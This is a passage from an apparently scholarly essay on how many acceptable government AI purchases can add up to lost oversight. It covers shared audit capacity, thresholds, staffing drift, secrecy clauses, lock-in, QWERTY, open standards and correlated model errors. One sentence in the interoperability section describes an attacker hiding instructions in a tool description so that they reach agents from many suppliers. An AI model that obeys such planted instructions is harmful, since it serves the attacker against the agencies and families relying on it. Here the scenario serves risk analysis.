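The evidence on lobbying mostly concerns trade rules rather than individual purchases. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Negotiations* reports that nearly every major industry group urged the US trade office to keep the USMCA's digital chapter intact. According to Policy Options, CCIA complained about Canadian digital measures in November 2025. In March 2026, it reports, the trade office used similar language when it listed Canada's plans for a government-controlled cloud as a trade barrier. The timing is consistent with successful lobbying but does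 not prove it, and lobbying over the rules does not show that the agencies buying under them chose badly.

To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator could first check the purchase file to see whether the buyer followed its own criteria and asked the obvious questions. The chatbot purchase would fail this test, and the food-aid tender would pass. The food-aid evaluators scored both bids correctly, so changing the criteria would change the result but training the evaluators would not. The investigator could next test whether better training changes what cities buy when prices and rules stay the same. If trained buyers choose systems they can inspect, bad buying was the main cause, but if they keep choosing closed systems, the cause is more likely the standards they work to.

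The interviews contain cases of both kinds. In one city, an IT director asked a supplier for basic information about its model's performance and was told this was "proprietary". City policy required an AI review, so she refused to buy. Her knowledge and authority changed the outcome, which fits the bad-buying explanation. In other cities, reviewers saw that a supplier fell short but had no power to stop the purchase, and it went ahead. More training would not have changed the outcome. The interviews do not settle whether the purchases were reasonable, because that depends on what the officials who signed knew and were obliged to consider.

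A skilled buyer may also be unable to get the information at any price. Suppliers often cited intellectual property when they refused cities' requests, including requests for accuracy figures by demographic group. Sanchez-Graells argues in *Implementation Challenges for the Procurement Act 2023* that public buyers cannot effectively regulate AI through contracts, because suppliers have more influence over the benchmarks and then control the self-assessments. If every supplier refuses, a competent agency has to choose between a system it cannot fully judge and no system. An agency with a growing backlog and too few caseworkers could often defend buying the system.

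Premise 1 is therefore too strong if it means that every purchase is reasonable. The wider argument could still hold if enough purchases are reasonable that governments would lose control even if they stopped making the unreasonable ones. Nobody has measured what share of purchases are reasonable, and it can't be determined from interviews in seven cities.

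## How acceptable choices add up to an outcome nobody chose

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn published *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, an essay on how sensible purchases can add up to a result that the buyers regret. The idea came to him from the end of passenger trains in Ithaca, New York. The train was the only reliable way into town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), which quotes the essay, recounts that people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The railway earned too little to keep running and closed the line in May 1959, which dismayed the same travellers.

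A traveller on a clear morning had good reason to drive, because one lost fare would not close the line and the train would still be there the next time it snowed. This was true of any single trip, but the railway had to keep or close the whole service, and it could judge demand only by the fares it took. Travellers also valued having a train to fall back on, but the railway did not charge for that, so someone who drove in fair weather and took the train in snow paid only for the snowy days.

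Kahn proposed a test for whether the closure was a mistake. Each resident would work out how much they would have pledged in prepaid tickets each year to keep the trains. Suppose the line needed $120,000 a year, and 5,000 residents would each have pledged $30, for a total of $150,000. If they bought only $90,000 worth of tickets, the railway closed a service that its customers valued at more than it cost. Kahn thought that residents would have pledged more than they actually spent on fares, but his evidence was his own introspection. If he was wrong about his neighbours, the closure was an ordinary business decision, even though some people disliked it.

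An aggregation failure is an outcome that nobody chose or wanted, produced by choices that were each acceptable on their own. Under Kahn's test, people must also have actually preferred the alternative at its full price. In procurement, the equivalent of the train might be a small supplier whose AI system caseworkers can inspect. Forty agencies each choose a cheaper closed system this year, assuming the inspectable one will still be on sale at the next tender, and the small supplier then goes out of business. This is an aggregation failure only if the agencies, or the public they serve, would have paid enough to keep the supplier going.

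The second premise, that a purchase affects other buyers and later choices, covers at least four mechanisms that call for different remedies.

### A cost passed to other agencies

Suppose ten agencies share one audit office, which checks their AI systems for errors. An agency that buys a new system gains a benefit worth 10 units of its budget. The new system also takes up auditors' time, so all ten agencies, including the buyer, get slower and less thorough checks, and each loses 2 units. The buyer is therefore 8 units better off from its own purchase. If all ten buy, each agency gains 10 units from its own system but loses 2 from each of the ten purchases, which leaves it 10 units worse off.

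| Agencies that buy | Result for each buyer | Result for each non-buyer | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | −2 | −10 |
| 5 | 0 | −10 | −50 |
| 9 | −8 | −18 | −90 |
| 10 | −10 | – | −100 |

Buying leaves an agency 8 better off whatever the others do. When the other nine have bought, it ends at minus 10 if it buys and minus 18 if it doesn't. But each purchase gains the buyer 10 and causes losses of 20 across the group, so every purchase, including the first, leaves the ten agencies worse off overall. If *n* agencies share the losses, and a purchase gains the buyer *g* and loses each agency *c*, the buyer benefits when *g* is more than *c*, but the group is worse off when *g* is less than *nc*. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 2 per agency, the buyer's interest conflicts with the group's once more than five agencies share the audit office. Buyers influence one another's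 preferences in Brian Arthur's model of adoption, but this conflict can arise without such influence.

The philosopher Derek Parfit analysed many such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a standard directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone follows it successfully, each person does worse by that standard than if nobody had. "Do what is best for your own agency" is self-defeating here. Parfit also showed that a standard cannot be self-defeating in this way if it gives everyone the same aim. If every contracting officer had a duty to all ten agencies jointly, the first would see a loss of 10 and decline to buy. The loss therefore comes from how the government divides its officials' duties.

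Following an argument usually credited to Ronald Coase, an economist might expect the agencies to make a deal. The first buyer would gain 8, while the other nine would lose 18 between them. If each of the nine paid it 1 not to buy, it would receive 9 instead of 8, and each of them would lose 1 instead of 2. A pledge by all ten not to buy would be simpler and would leave each agency at zero instead of minus 10. Ten agencies whose heads meet every month and can see one another's contracts might well keep such a pledge.

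Several things make a deal harder in practice. Each agency can still gain 8 by breaking the pledge. Someone also has to measure the cost of 2 before anyone can bargain over it, and no budget has a line for slower audits. A legislature that votes money for food aid may not let the agency use it to pay a neighbour not to buy. If such payments were allowed, an agency with no plans to buy could threaten to do so to collect 9. A deal is also harder in a larger group, since ten agencies form 45 pairs, while 600, about the size of the GovAI Coalition, form nearly 180,000.

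An authority above the agencies can prevent this kind of failure, even though bargaining cannot. If the audit office charged 18 for each new system, which is the cost to the other nine agencies, an agency would buy only systems worth more than 20 to it, and those are the purchases that benefit the group. Central purchasing rules can have a similar effect. The remedy is known, but someone with power over all the buyers has to notice the cost and set the charge.

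### A threshold that one more system crosses

An audit office may also take on new systems without any loss of quality until it reaches its capacity. Suppose the law tells it to check every system each year and to treat all agencies alike. A full check takes 50 working days, and the auditors have 1,000 working days a year between them, enough for twenty systems. When a twenty-first arrives, the office replaces every full check with a questionnaire that suppliers fill in themselves, so none of the twenty-one systems gets proper scrutiny.

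Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains why it would be a mistake to blame the last buyer in what he calls triggering cases, where a harm follows once enough people have acted. If exactly twenty-one agencies buy, the full checks would have survived had any one of them not bought, whether it was the first buyer or the last. If twenty-five agencies buy, no single agency could have saved the checks by not buying, because twenty-four buyers would also have been too many.

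Kagan's own example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know how many chickens others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of being in a group of exactly the size that triggers a new crate. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore one more chicken raised. The same arithmetic applies to the audit office. Suppose losing full checks would harm all agencies by 600 in total, and a buyer thinks every number of other buyers from 0 to 29 is equally likely. The buyer then has a 1 in 30 chance of being one of exactly 21 buyers, so the expected harm is 20, twice the 10 that the buyer gains.

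But a buyer often knows more than that. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print more only if sales passed 18,000. A buyer who knows this can be nearly certain that one more purchase will change nothing, because sales are so unlikely to land exactly on that threshold. Budolfson concludes that where a system has slack, the expected effect of one act can be far below the average effect of all such acts.

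Both arguments apply to audit offices, at different times. If agencies have run eight to ten systems for years and the office can check twenty, another purchase is safe. Once they run nineteen or twenty, another purchase is much more dangerous than the average purchase. Kagan imagines a light on the butcher's counter that turns yellow when the next purchase will trigger an order. An audit office could give a similar warning by publishing how many systems it checks and how many staff days remain.

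### Drift by one buyer over time

One agency can produce an aggregation failure by itself. The food-aid agency starts with 60 caseworkers, and each quarter it leaves one retiree's post unfilled because the AI system can cover the work. Each unfilled post saves $80,000 a year. If the system broke down, 59 caseworkers would cope about as well as 60, and the same seems true of 58 compared with 59. After ten years the agency has 20 caseworkers and cannot process its caseload by hand, but nobody can identify which unfilled post made the difference.

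Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) gave this pattern its best-known form. A man wears a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings numbered from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may stay where he is or go up one setting, but he may never go back down. Neighbouring settings feel exactly alike to him, but the highest ones are agonising. He receives $10,000 for each increase, according to *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009), The Varsity's report on a talk about the puzzle by the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum.

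Each week he has reason to go up a setting, because he gets $10,000 and feels no worse. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and would gladly give it all back to return to zero. His preferences are not transitive, because he prefers each setting to the one before it but doesn't prefer the last to the first. Standard theories of rational choice assume transitive preferences, so they are hard to apply to him. Quinn wrote that "most of us are like him in one way or another" (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, 2013), and gave eating, smoking and idleness as examples.

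A rational planner could try to avoid this position by choosing in advance a setting that pays well and hurts little, then stopping there, as Quinn recommended. But suppose the man planned to stop at 200. Once he gets there, setting 201 would pay him another $10,000 and feel the same, so if he should act on his preferences, he should go on. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers whether the answer depends on when it is rational to revise an existing intention. That approach suits this case well because the man knew when he made his plan that 201 would look attractive from 200, and he has learned nothing since that would justify a change.

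For the agency, the corresponding plan is to set a minimum number of staff. It could resolve to keep at least 35 trained caseworkers and have each of them settle some cases by hand. A single buyer can prevent drift more easily than it can prevent harm to its neighbours, because no other agency has to agree.

But different people make an agency's decisions over time. The director who set the minimum may leave, and the budget comes up for review every year. A new director compares 35 caseworkers with 34, sees a saving of $80,000 and finds no measurable loss. That director never resolved to stop, so an argument about keeping one's own resolutions has less force. New circumstances, such as a budget cut, may also justify revising any plan. The objection does show that drift is avoidable, but an agency needs a rule that binds people who did not write it to avoid drift.

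### A harm too small to notice in any one purchase

In *Self torture and group beneficence*, Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) connect Quinn's puzzle to better-known puzzles about groups, in which many people each do something with a tiny effect. In Parfit's version, a thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference that the victim can feel, but by the end of the day the pain is severe. Parfit then changes the arrangement so that each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, yet each of these "harmless torturers" can say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

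Secrecy clauses in contracts could add up in this way. Imagine that a thousand county offices use the same AI product, and each publishes 100 decisions a year that have been checked for errors. Researchers pool the 100,000 decisions and find that 5 percent are wrong, with a margin of error of about 0.135 percentage points. One county then gets a discount for agreeing to keep its results secret. The margin widens by less than 0.0001 of a percentage point, which is too little to matter to the researchers.

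Once 990 counties have accepted the same offer, only 1,000 decisions are left and the margin of error is about 1.35 percentage points. The true error rate could be anywhere from 3.65 to 6.35 percent, so researchers can no longer tell whether it is above a limit of, say, 6 percent. The margin widened gradually, without the sudden collapse that occurred at the audit office.

A harm too small to notice is harder to correct than a harm of 2 to each neighbour. If a government ordered its agencies to count their effects on others, the ten agencies that share an audit office would stop buying. A county that obeyed the same order would estimate the effect of its secrecy clause, round it to zero and sign. Parfit advised also asking whether an act belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In a tender, a county would ask what would happen if every county accepted the clause.

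Kagan denies that harms of this kind can exist in their pure form, because some single step must make a difference. In his proof, we ask the victim "Are you in pain?" at every setting. The victim says no at zero. If each setting feels just like the one before, the victim must give the same answer every time, and so must still say no at setting 1,000. But at setting 1,000 the victim is in agony and says yes, so at least one step must have felt different. Kagan concludes that these are really triggering cases, and that each torturer should count the risk of being the one who makes the difference.

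Parfit answered differently, arguing that a pain can get slightly better or worse without the sufferer noticing. In his example, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, and a thousand thirsty men share the water equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Once the men have a tenth of a pint each, they cannot notice such a small addition. If unnoticeable changes never counted, no further pint would relieve anyone's thirst, and a full pint would relieve thirst no better than a tenth of a pint, which is absurd. On this view, each harmless torturer does a great deal of harm, spread thinly over a thousand people. Kagan finds it hard to take the idea of an unfelt increase in pain seriously.

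Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, suggests that an act can help bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it. She also argues that what a contribution expresses cannot by itself explain why people should contribute. If expressing concern for the thirsty men were enough, holding up a supportive banner would do as well as giving water. Similarly, a county that signed a public statement in favour of open data and then accepted the secrecy clause would have expressed support for open data without helping to bring it about.

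The example of the secrecy clauses holds whichever of these philosophers is right. Whether or not pain can increase by amounts too small to feel, a margin of error can certainly increase by amounts too small to matter to anyone, and each county does widen it. If Kagan is right about some other case, that case involves a threshold that nobody can locate in advance. His argument would then give a reason to hesitate to an official who cares about everyone, but not to one whose duties stop at the agency's own budget and services. The second official could still justify the purchase on local grounds.

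### Who can be blamed for the total

When the result comes to light, people look for someone to blame. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. He rejected two common answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the organisation as a whole. He preferred to judge officials one at a time, by asking whether what they did or failed to do was a cause of the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

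These criteria rule out some familiar excuses. Suppose twenty-one purchases are enough to end the full checks, twenty-five agencies have bought systems, and one contracting officer says the checks would have ended without his purchase. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that if this kind of excuse clears one person, it clears all the others, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had the other acts not been enough. If any four purchases are left out, each of the remaining twenty-one is necessary, so every officer's purchase counts as a cause.

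Causing an outcome is not enough for blame, and most of the officers would have an excuse. Ignorance excuses them if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An officer who bought an AI system before anyone had counted such systems could not have known that the audit office was nearly at capacity. This excuse gets weaker once the office has published a warning, because Thompson expects competent officials to anticipate common patterns of failure, even if they cannot foresee a particular one. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose their options, so he asks which alternatives were realistically open to them. An officer with no criterion for audit costs could not safely have marked a bid down for them, but the people who wrote the criteria had more freedom.

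Thompson (2014) accepts in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that this method has a limit, because even after everyone has received their share of blame, the harm can exceed the sum of what individuals did wrong. His cases are the failure to prevent the September 11 attacks, the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the financial crisis that began in 2007, and he finds many individual mistakes in each. A pure aggregation failure is a harder case because every purchase was acceptable, so the buyers made no mistakes to add up.

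Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that philosophers are too quick to find such shortfalls in individual responsibility, and they attribute the error mainly to method. The way an investigator describes the outcome affects whether anyone can be held responsible for it. Thompson points out that no identifiable person may be responsible for the "environmental harm" from an oil spill, while several may be responsible for failing to take the usual safety precautions in drilling a well. "The state lost control of its benefits system" is similarly vague. An investigator might identify some of the people responsible by asking who replaced the full checks with questionnaires and who refused the auditors' request for more staff.

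Thompson proposes making named people responsible for the design of the organisation. They would look for structural faults and either correct them or recommend changes, and they would be held accountable if they didn't. Before the Gulf spill, one US agency both promoted and regulated offshore drilling, and the government later split it into three. An office told to both speed up AI purchases and check the systems would have similarly conflicting duties. Overseers also need to be independent and know the organisation well, and Thompson admits that these requirements can conflict. This tension could be severe with AI systems, because the people who know a product best often work for its supplier.

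Under Thompson's criteria, signing one of twenty-five acceptable contracts does not make an official blameworthy for the loss of the audits. Officials are more plausibly to blame if they knew the contracts were using up the auditors' time, had the power to fund more auditors or change the buying rules, and did neither. Sometimes nobody had both the knowledge and the authority, and the officials with authority had no duty to find out. Nobody may then deserve blame for the first failure, but anyone who could have created the oversight post afterwards and chose not to would have a much weaker excuse for the next one.

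## How one buyer's choice sways the next buyer's

A purchase can change what the next buyer wants. Agencies that share an audit office, by contrast, harm one another without changing what anyone wants to buy. In the food-aid example, the neighbouring state bought its AI caseworker partly because it had seen the product work next door. Its purchase makes the product more attractive to a third state, because the supplier has now learned from two caseloads and more caseworkers know how to use the system. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a product becomes more valuable as more buyers adopt it.

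Economist Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Each side becomes more attractive as more drivers choose it, so everyone ends up on the same side. Nobody can predict which side, because a dog running into the road at the right moment might decide it.

### When a lead settles the market

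In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two products, A and B. Each buyer is replacing worn-out equipment, so it cannot wait, and it keeps whatever it buys. Half the buyers (type R) lean towards A, and the rest (type S) lean towards B. A buyer's payoff depends on its type and on how many earlier buyers chose each product (nA and nB).

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
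|---|---|---|
| R buyer | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S buyer | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

The first term in each cell is the buyer's own taste, so aR is larger than bR, and bS is larger than aS. The numbers r and s measure how much each earlier buyer adds. An S buyer goes against its own taste and buys A when aS + s·nA is more than bS + s·nB, which rearranges to

nA − nB > (bS − aS)/s.

Likewise, an R buyer buys B instead of A when nB − nA > (aR − bR)/r. Once either product's lead passes its threshold, both types buy the leader. Every further sale widens the lead, so no later buyer has a reason to choose the other product. Arthur calls this lock-in. It results entirely from other buyers' choices, before anyone has faced the cost of changing supplier.

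Suppose each type of buyer values its favourite product at 2 more than the other, and each earlier purchase of a product adds 0.5 to its value. When one product leads by 4 purchases, buyers who prefer the other are indifferent, since 2/0.5 = 4. At a lead of 5, they buy the leading product too. Until then, each sale is equally likely to go to either product, provided that indifferent buyers follow their own taste. With fair coin tosses, it takes *k*² tosses on average for heads or tails to get *k* ahead, so this market settles on one product after 25 purchases on average.

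The earliest sales matter most. A's chance of taking the market is (5 + its current lead)/10, which is 50 percent at the start and 60 percent once the first buyer has chosen A. If 60 percent of buyers lean towards A, a formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* puts A's chance at about 88 percent. In the other 12 percent of cases, B takes the whole market even though most buyers would have preferred A.

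The result also depends on how much each earlier buyer adds to a product's value for the next. If fifty state agencies each buy once, then in about nine cases out of ten one product reaches a lead of 5 before they have all bought. If each earlier buyer adds only 0.1, the lead has to reach 21, which would happen in fewer than one case in a hundred with fifty agencies. The model therefore predicts that a single AI caseworker will win the market only if agencies gain a good deal from one another's purchases.

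Returns can also fall with adoption. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites. An AI supplier would have a similar problem if its support staff could not keep up with new customers. Later buyers would turn to the less popular product. In Arthur's model, the market then stays split about evenly, whatever order the buyers arrive in.

### How the worse product can win

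R and S buyers disagree about which product is better, so neither result is plainly a mistake. Arthur also considered buyers who all have the same taste. Suppose product A is worth 10 + 0.1*n* to a buyer and product B is worth 8 + 0.3*n*, where *n* is the number of earlier buyers of that product.

| Earlier buyers of the product | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 20 | 12 | 14 |
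| 30 | 13 | 17 |
| 100 | 20 | 38 |

The first buyer picks A because it is worth 10 and B is worth 8. Each purchase of A adds 0.1 to its value for later buyers, so the second buyer compares 10.1 with 8 and also picks A, as does everyone after that. After 30 purchases, A is worth 13. B would have been worth 17 after as many purchases, but nobody has bought it, so the next buyer compares 13 with 8. The first 30 buyers get a total of 343.5 from A and would have got 370.5 from B. All of them had a sound local reason for choosing A. Each purchase of B would have added 0.3 to its value for every later buyer of B, but no agency's budget rewards it for helping agencies that have not bought yet.

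The mistake is much cheaper to prevent than to correct. At the start, someone who wanted B to win could pay the first buyer 2 to choose it, the second 1.7, and so on. After seven payments totalling about 7.7, B would be the better choice without a subsidy. After thirty purchases of A, the same plan would require paying seventeen buyers a total of about 44. Arthur concluded that small subsidies to the losing product achieve nothing once the market has settled, and that a government with a clear favourite should support it at the outset. But the government would then have to know that early which product will turn out better.

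### The dispute over QWERTY

Arthur wrote in 1983 that nobody had yet shown that his results applied to a real economy. The best-known attempt to show this is about the typewriter. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) recounts how the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early machine to stop its metal typebars from jamming. Remington took over manufacture in 1873, but the United States still had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon built machines without typebars, some with more sensible keyboards.

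But touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s, began on Remington's keyboard. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew QWERTY, and typists learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. Because manufacturers could change their keys cheaply and typists could not easily retrain, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too between 1895 and 1905. David concluded that competition had led the industry to standardise too early on "the wrong system". As evidence, he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists who retrained on the rival Dvorak keyboard reportedly repaid the cost within ten days.

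Liebowitz and Margolis's *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Their 1996 *Reason* article, *Typing Errors*, examines a Navy study in which fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak became 75 percent faster, while eighteen retrained on QWERTY became 28 percent faster. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first and last test scores, and the QWERTY group's from averages of its first four and last four. Averaging the starting scores was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's top expert on such studies, and a later researcher reported that he had run this one himself.

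The economic historian Douglas Puffert partly agrees with each side. The studies that Liebowitz and Margolis trust put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent, and the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10 percent. Either figure is too small to justify retraining the world's typists. But Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about who taught typing. They argued that makers of other keyboards could have offered training, but did not show that any did so when it mattered.

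Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, dispute the idea that QWERTY began as an accident. They report that typing the text of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* on the early machine would have made neighbouring typebars strike one after the other 146 times with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 with Dvorak. Sholes had therefore solved the jamming problem very well. But David's argument is about the years after typebars stopped jamming, when this advantage no longer counted. Early buyers still plausibly decided the layout for later ones, but QWERTY is a poor example of a large loss.

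Liebowitz and Margolis call such a loss a market failure only if someone could have foreseen the better outcome and reached it for less than it was worth. Puffert's best candidate is the small coal wagon that British railways used until the mid-twentieth century. Larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old ones had gone. The law also required the railways to either carry the old wagons at fixed rates or compensate their owners. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised the railways and the collieries. Arthur's mechanism explains only part of this, since divided ownership and regulation were much of the reason the small wagons lasted. Public procurement is similar in that many separate agencies would have to change together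 under rules that none of them wrote.

### Whether buyers can coordinate

Spulber (2008) argues in *Unlocking Technology* that lock-in of this kind is rare because buyers and suppliers have good reasons to prevent it. Arthur's buyers look only at past sales and never talk to one another, so Spulber thinks the model assumes the short-sightedness that produces its result. Real buyers also think about who will join them later. If agencies gain from later buyers as well as earlier ones, thirty agencies that agree on B get 17 each instead of 13. None of them gains by breaking the agreement, unlike the agencies in the audit-office example, which each had 8 to gain from breaking their pledge.

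Large groups find it harder to negotiate, but Spulber expects suppliers to coordinate them through advertising and pricing. The company that owns B could sell at a loss to its first seven customers and recover the money from later ones. Arthur's model leaves this out because nobody owns the products in it. AI suppliers do own their products, and a central deal such as OneGov can quickly bring many agencies to one product. But the owner of the worse product can also cut its prices, and may have more money to spend.

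Laboratory evidence on lock-in is mixed. Hossain and Morgan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), ran sixty rounds of competition between two platforms, and their subjects never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a head start. Heggedal and Helland (2012) replicated this result, but it no longer held when they raised some of the payoffs for combinations of choices that players would not be expected to settle on. Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) adds that rational expectations about later buyers can make lock-in worse. If every agency expects one product to win, each has a reason to buy it.

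Spulber's buyers settle on the product that benefits them most by their own measure, so coordination can protect buyers from a product they would themselves call worse. But it does nothing about effects that their criteria leave out. In the food-aid tender, the closed system beat the inspectable one because the criteria gave no marks for oversight. Agencies that used those criteria and coordinated perfectly would all have bought the closed system, and sooner. Coordination could help with oversight if agencies made oversight part of their agreement, as members of the GovAI Coalition did when they adopted a common set of questions for suppliers.

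### Two kinds of compatibility

Interoperability can weaken or strengthen the pull towards the leader, depending on which products work together.

Compatibility between rival products weakens this effect. Suppose A and B can exchange records, so that a buyer of either product benefits half as much from each user of the other product as from each user of its own. Each sale by which the leader is ahead then gives it a net advantage of 0.25 instead of 0.5. An agency that prefers the trailing product by 2 buys the leading product only when the lead passes 8. The market therefore settles when the lead reaches 9, which takes 81 purchases on average instead of 25. If the products are fully compatible, users of both count equally, and each agency can buy the product it prefers, however large the lead.

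Compatibility within one supplier's range has the opposite effect. Suppose every agency already uses office software from the company that makes assistant A, and A works so well with that software that every buyer values A by an extra 1.5. S buyers now prefer B by only 0.5, so they choose A once it is 2 ahead. R buyers prefer A by 3.5, so they choose B only once it is 8 ahead. Starting from equal sales, A wins 80 percent of the time instead of 50. A contracting officer who asks for "interoperability" without saying with what could reward compatibility within one supplier's range.

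Spulber expects firms to connect their products when doing so is efficient, and notes that almost all telephone networks connect to one another. Industry bodies write common standards, and other firms sell converters. His argument is strongest where suppliers are of similar size. In the model, a supplier with a large lead gives up its main advantage by connecting fully to a smaller rival, so it may need pressure from its customers to connect.

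Open standards, published specifications that any supplier may follow, are one way for customers to push. In 2024, Anthropic published one for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data, the Model Context Protocol. Without a standard, the food-aid agency might have to pay for new connections to the tax office and its other partners whenever it changed agents. If the partners and the competing agents all follow the same standard, the agency can replace its agent and keep the connections.

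But buyers can then become dependent on the standard itself. Railways can buy locomotives from many makers, yet more than half the world's routes still use a track width of 4 feet 8½ inches. Puffert traces this width to the coal tramways where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. Most engineers have favoured wider track, but a railway that changes its width when its neighbours don't can no longer run trains on their lines.

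A standard can also spread a fault to otherwise unrelated products. Suppose a standard has agents read a plain-text description of every tool they connect to. An attacker who hides instructions in one of these descriptions could then reach agents from many suppliers, and switching between those suppliers would not protect a buyer.

To see the effect on risk, suppose twenty agencies use one supplier's own connector and twenty use another's, and each connector has an independent 5 percent chance of a serious flaw in any year. Flaws then affect an average of two agencies a year, with a 0.25 percent chance of affecting all forty in the same year. If all forty move to one standard with the same 5 percent chance of a flaw, the average stays at two, but the chance that all are affected rises to 5 percent. Wider inspection might make the standard safer than either connector, and a single repair could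 fix it everywhere. Yet even if its risk fell to 1 percent, all forty agencies would be four times as likely to fail together as they were with two connectors. In that case, they couldn't cover for one another as they could in an ordinary failure.

### Many agencies, the same model

The AI model inside the product can be a common point of failure too. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with farms that all plant one crop. A bad update could affect all these decision-makers on the same day. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. The group's decisions can get worse overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each user considered alone.

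A simplified case shows how a more accurate tool can do more damage. Families in need apply to three aid programmes with similar rules, each run by a different agency. If each agency has its own tool, which wrongly rejects 15 percent of eligible families, and the tools err independently, 0.34 percent of eligible families are rejected by all three. The agencies then switch to one better tool, which wrongly rejects only 10 percent. Since it treats a family's three applications alike, 10 percent of eligible families now get no aid, about thirty times as many as before. The shared tool makes fewer mistakes, and fewer eligible families are rejected at least once (10 percent instead of 39 percent), but each family it wrongly rejects is now shut out of all three programmes.

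Recent theory suggests that the harm has limits. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest loss that selfish choices can cause in one model of a hiring market, and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the harm is modest when firms can freely decide whether to share a technology. It also points out that a shared system could average the estimates of many different models and do at least as well as they would separately. These last two points are less reassuring for agencies, because a central deal or an existing office contract can narrow their choice, and averaging helps only if someone still maintains models that differ.

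*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence on how much today's models differ. It uses results from two public leaderboards, HELM and Hugging Face, to count how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
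| Expected from random guessing | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. For example, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. Errors were also strongly correlated in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. If the pattern holds, agencies that each buy the best model available will end up with similar mistakes, even if they choose different suppliers.

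Nikhil Garg, one of the researchers on that study, later co-wrote a challenge to this way of measuring monoculture. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) points out that models can succeed and fail together simply because some questions are harder than others. For example, two unrelated models that are each right 80 percent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 68 percent of questions if all the questions were equally hard. If each model were instead 99 percent accurate on half the questions and 61 percent accurate on the other half, that figure would rise to 75 percent. When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty in the data from the two leaderboards, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

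In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, and the correlation also seemed to vanish. Any question that all the models missed looked like a hard question, because there were no different models to compare them with. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. So they could not say whether the HELM models are independent or so similar that the method cannot detect the correlation.

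An agency can use both studies. The unadjusted figure is the relevant one for judging whether two systems will fail on the same families, because a family whose case both models get wrong loses out twice, whatever the reason. The adjusted figure is useful for judging whether buying from a different supplier would help. If hard cases cause the shared errors, another model of the same kind will not help much, and the agency needs people to review those cases.

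*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, but part of that correlation comes from how it measures error. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias.

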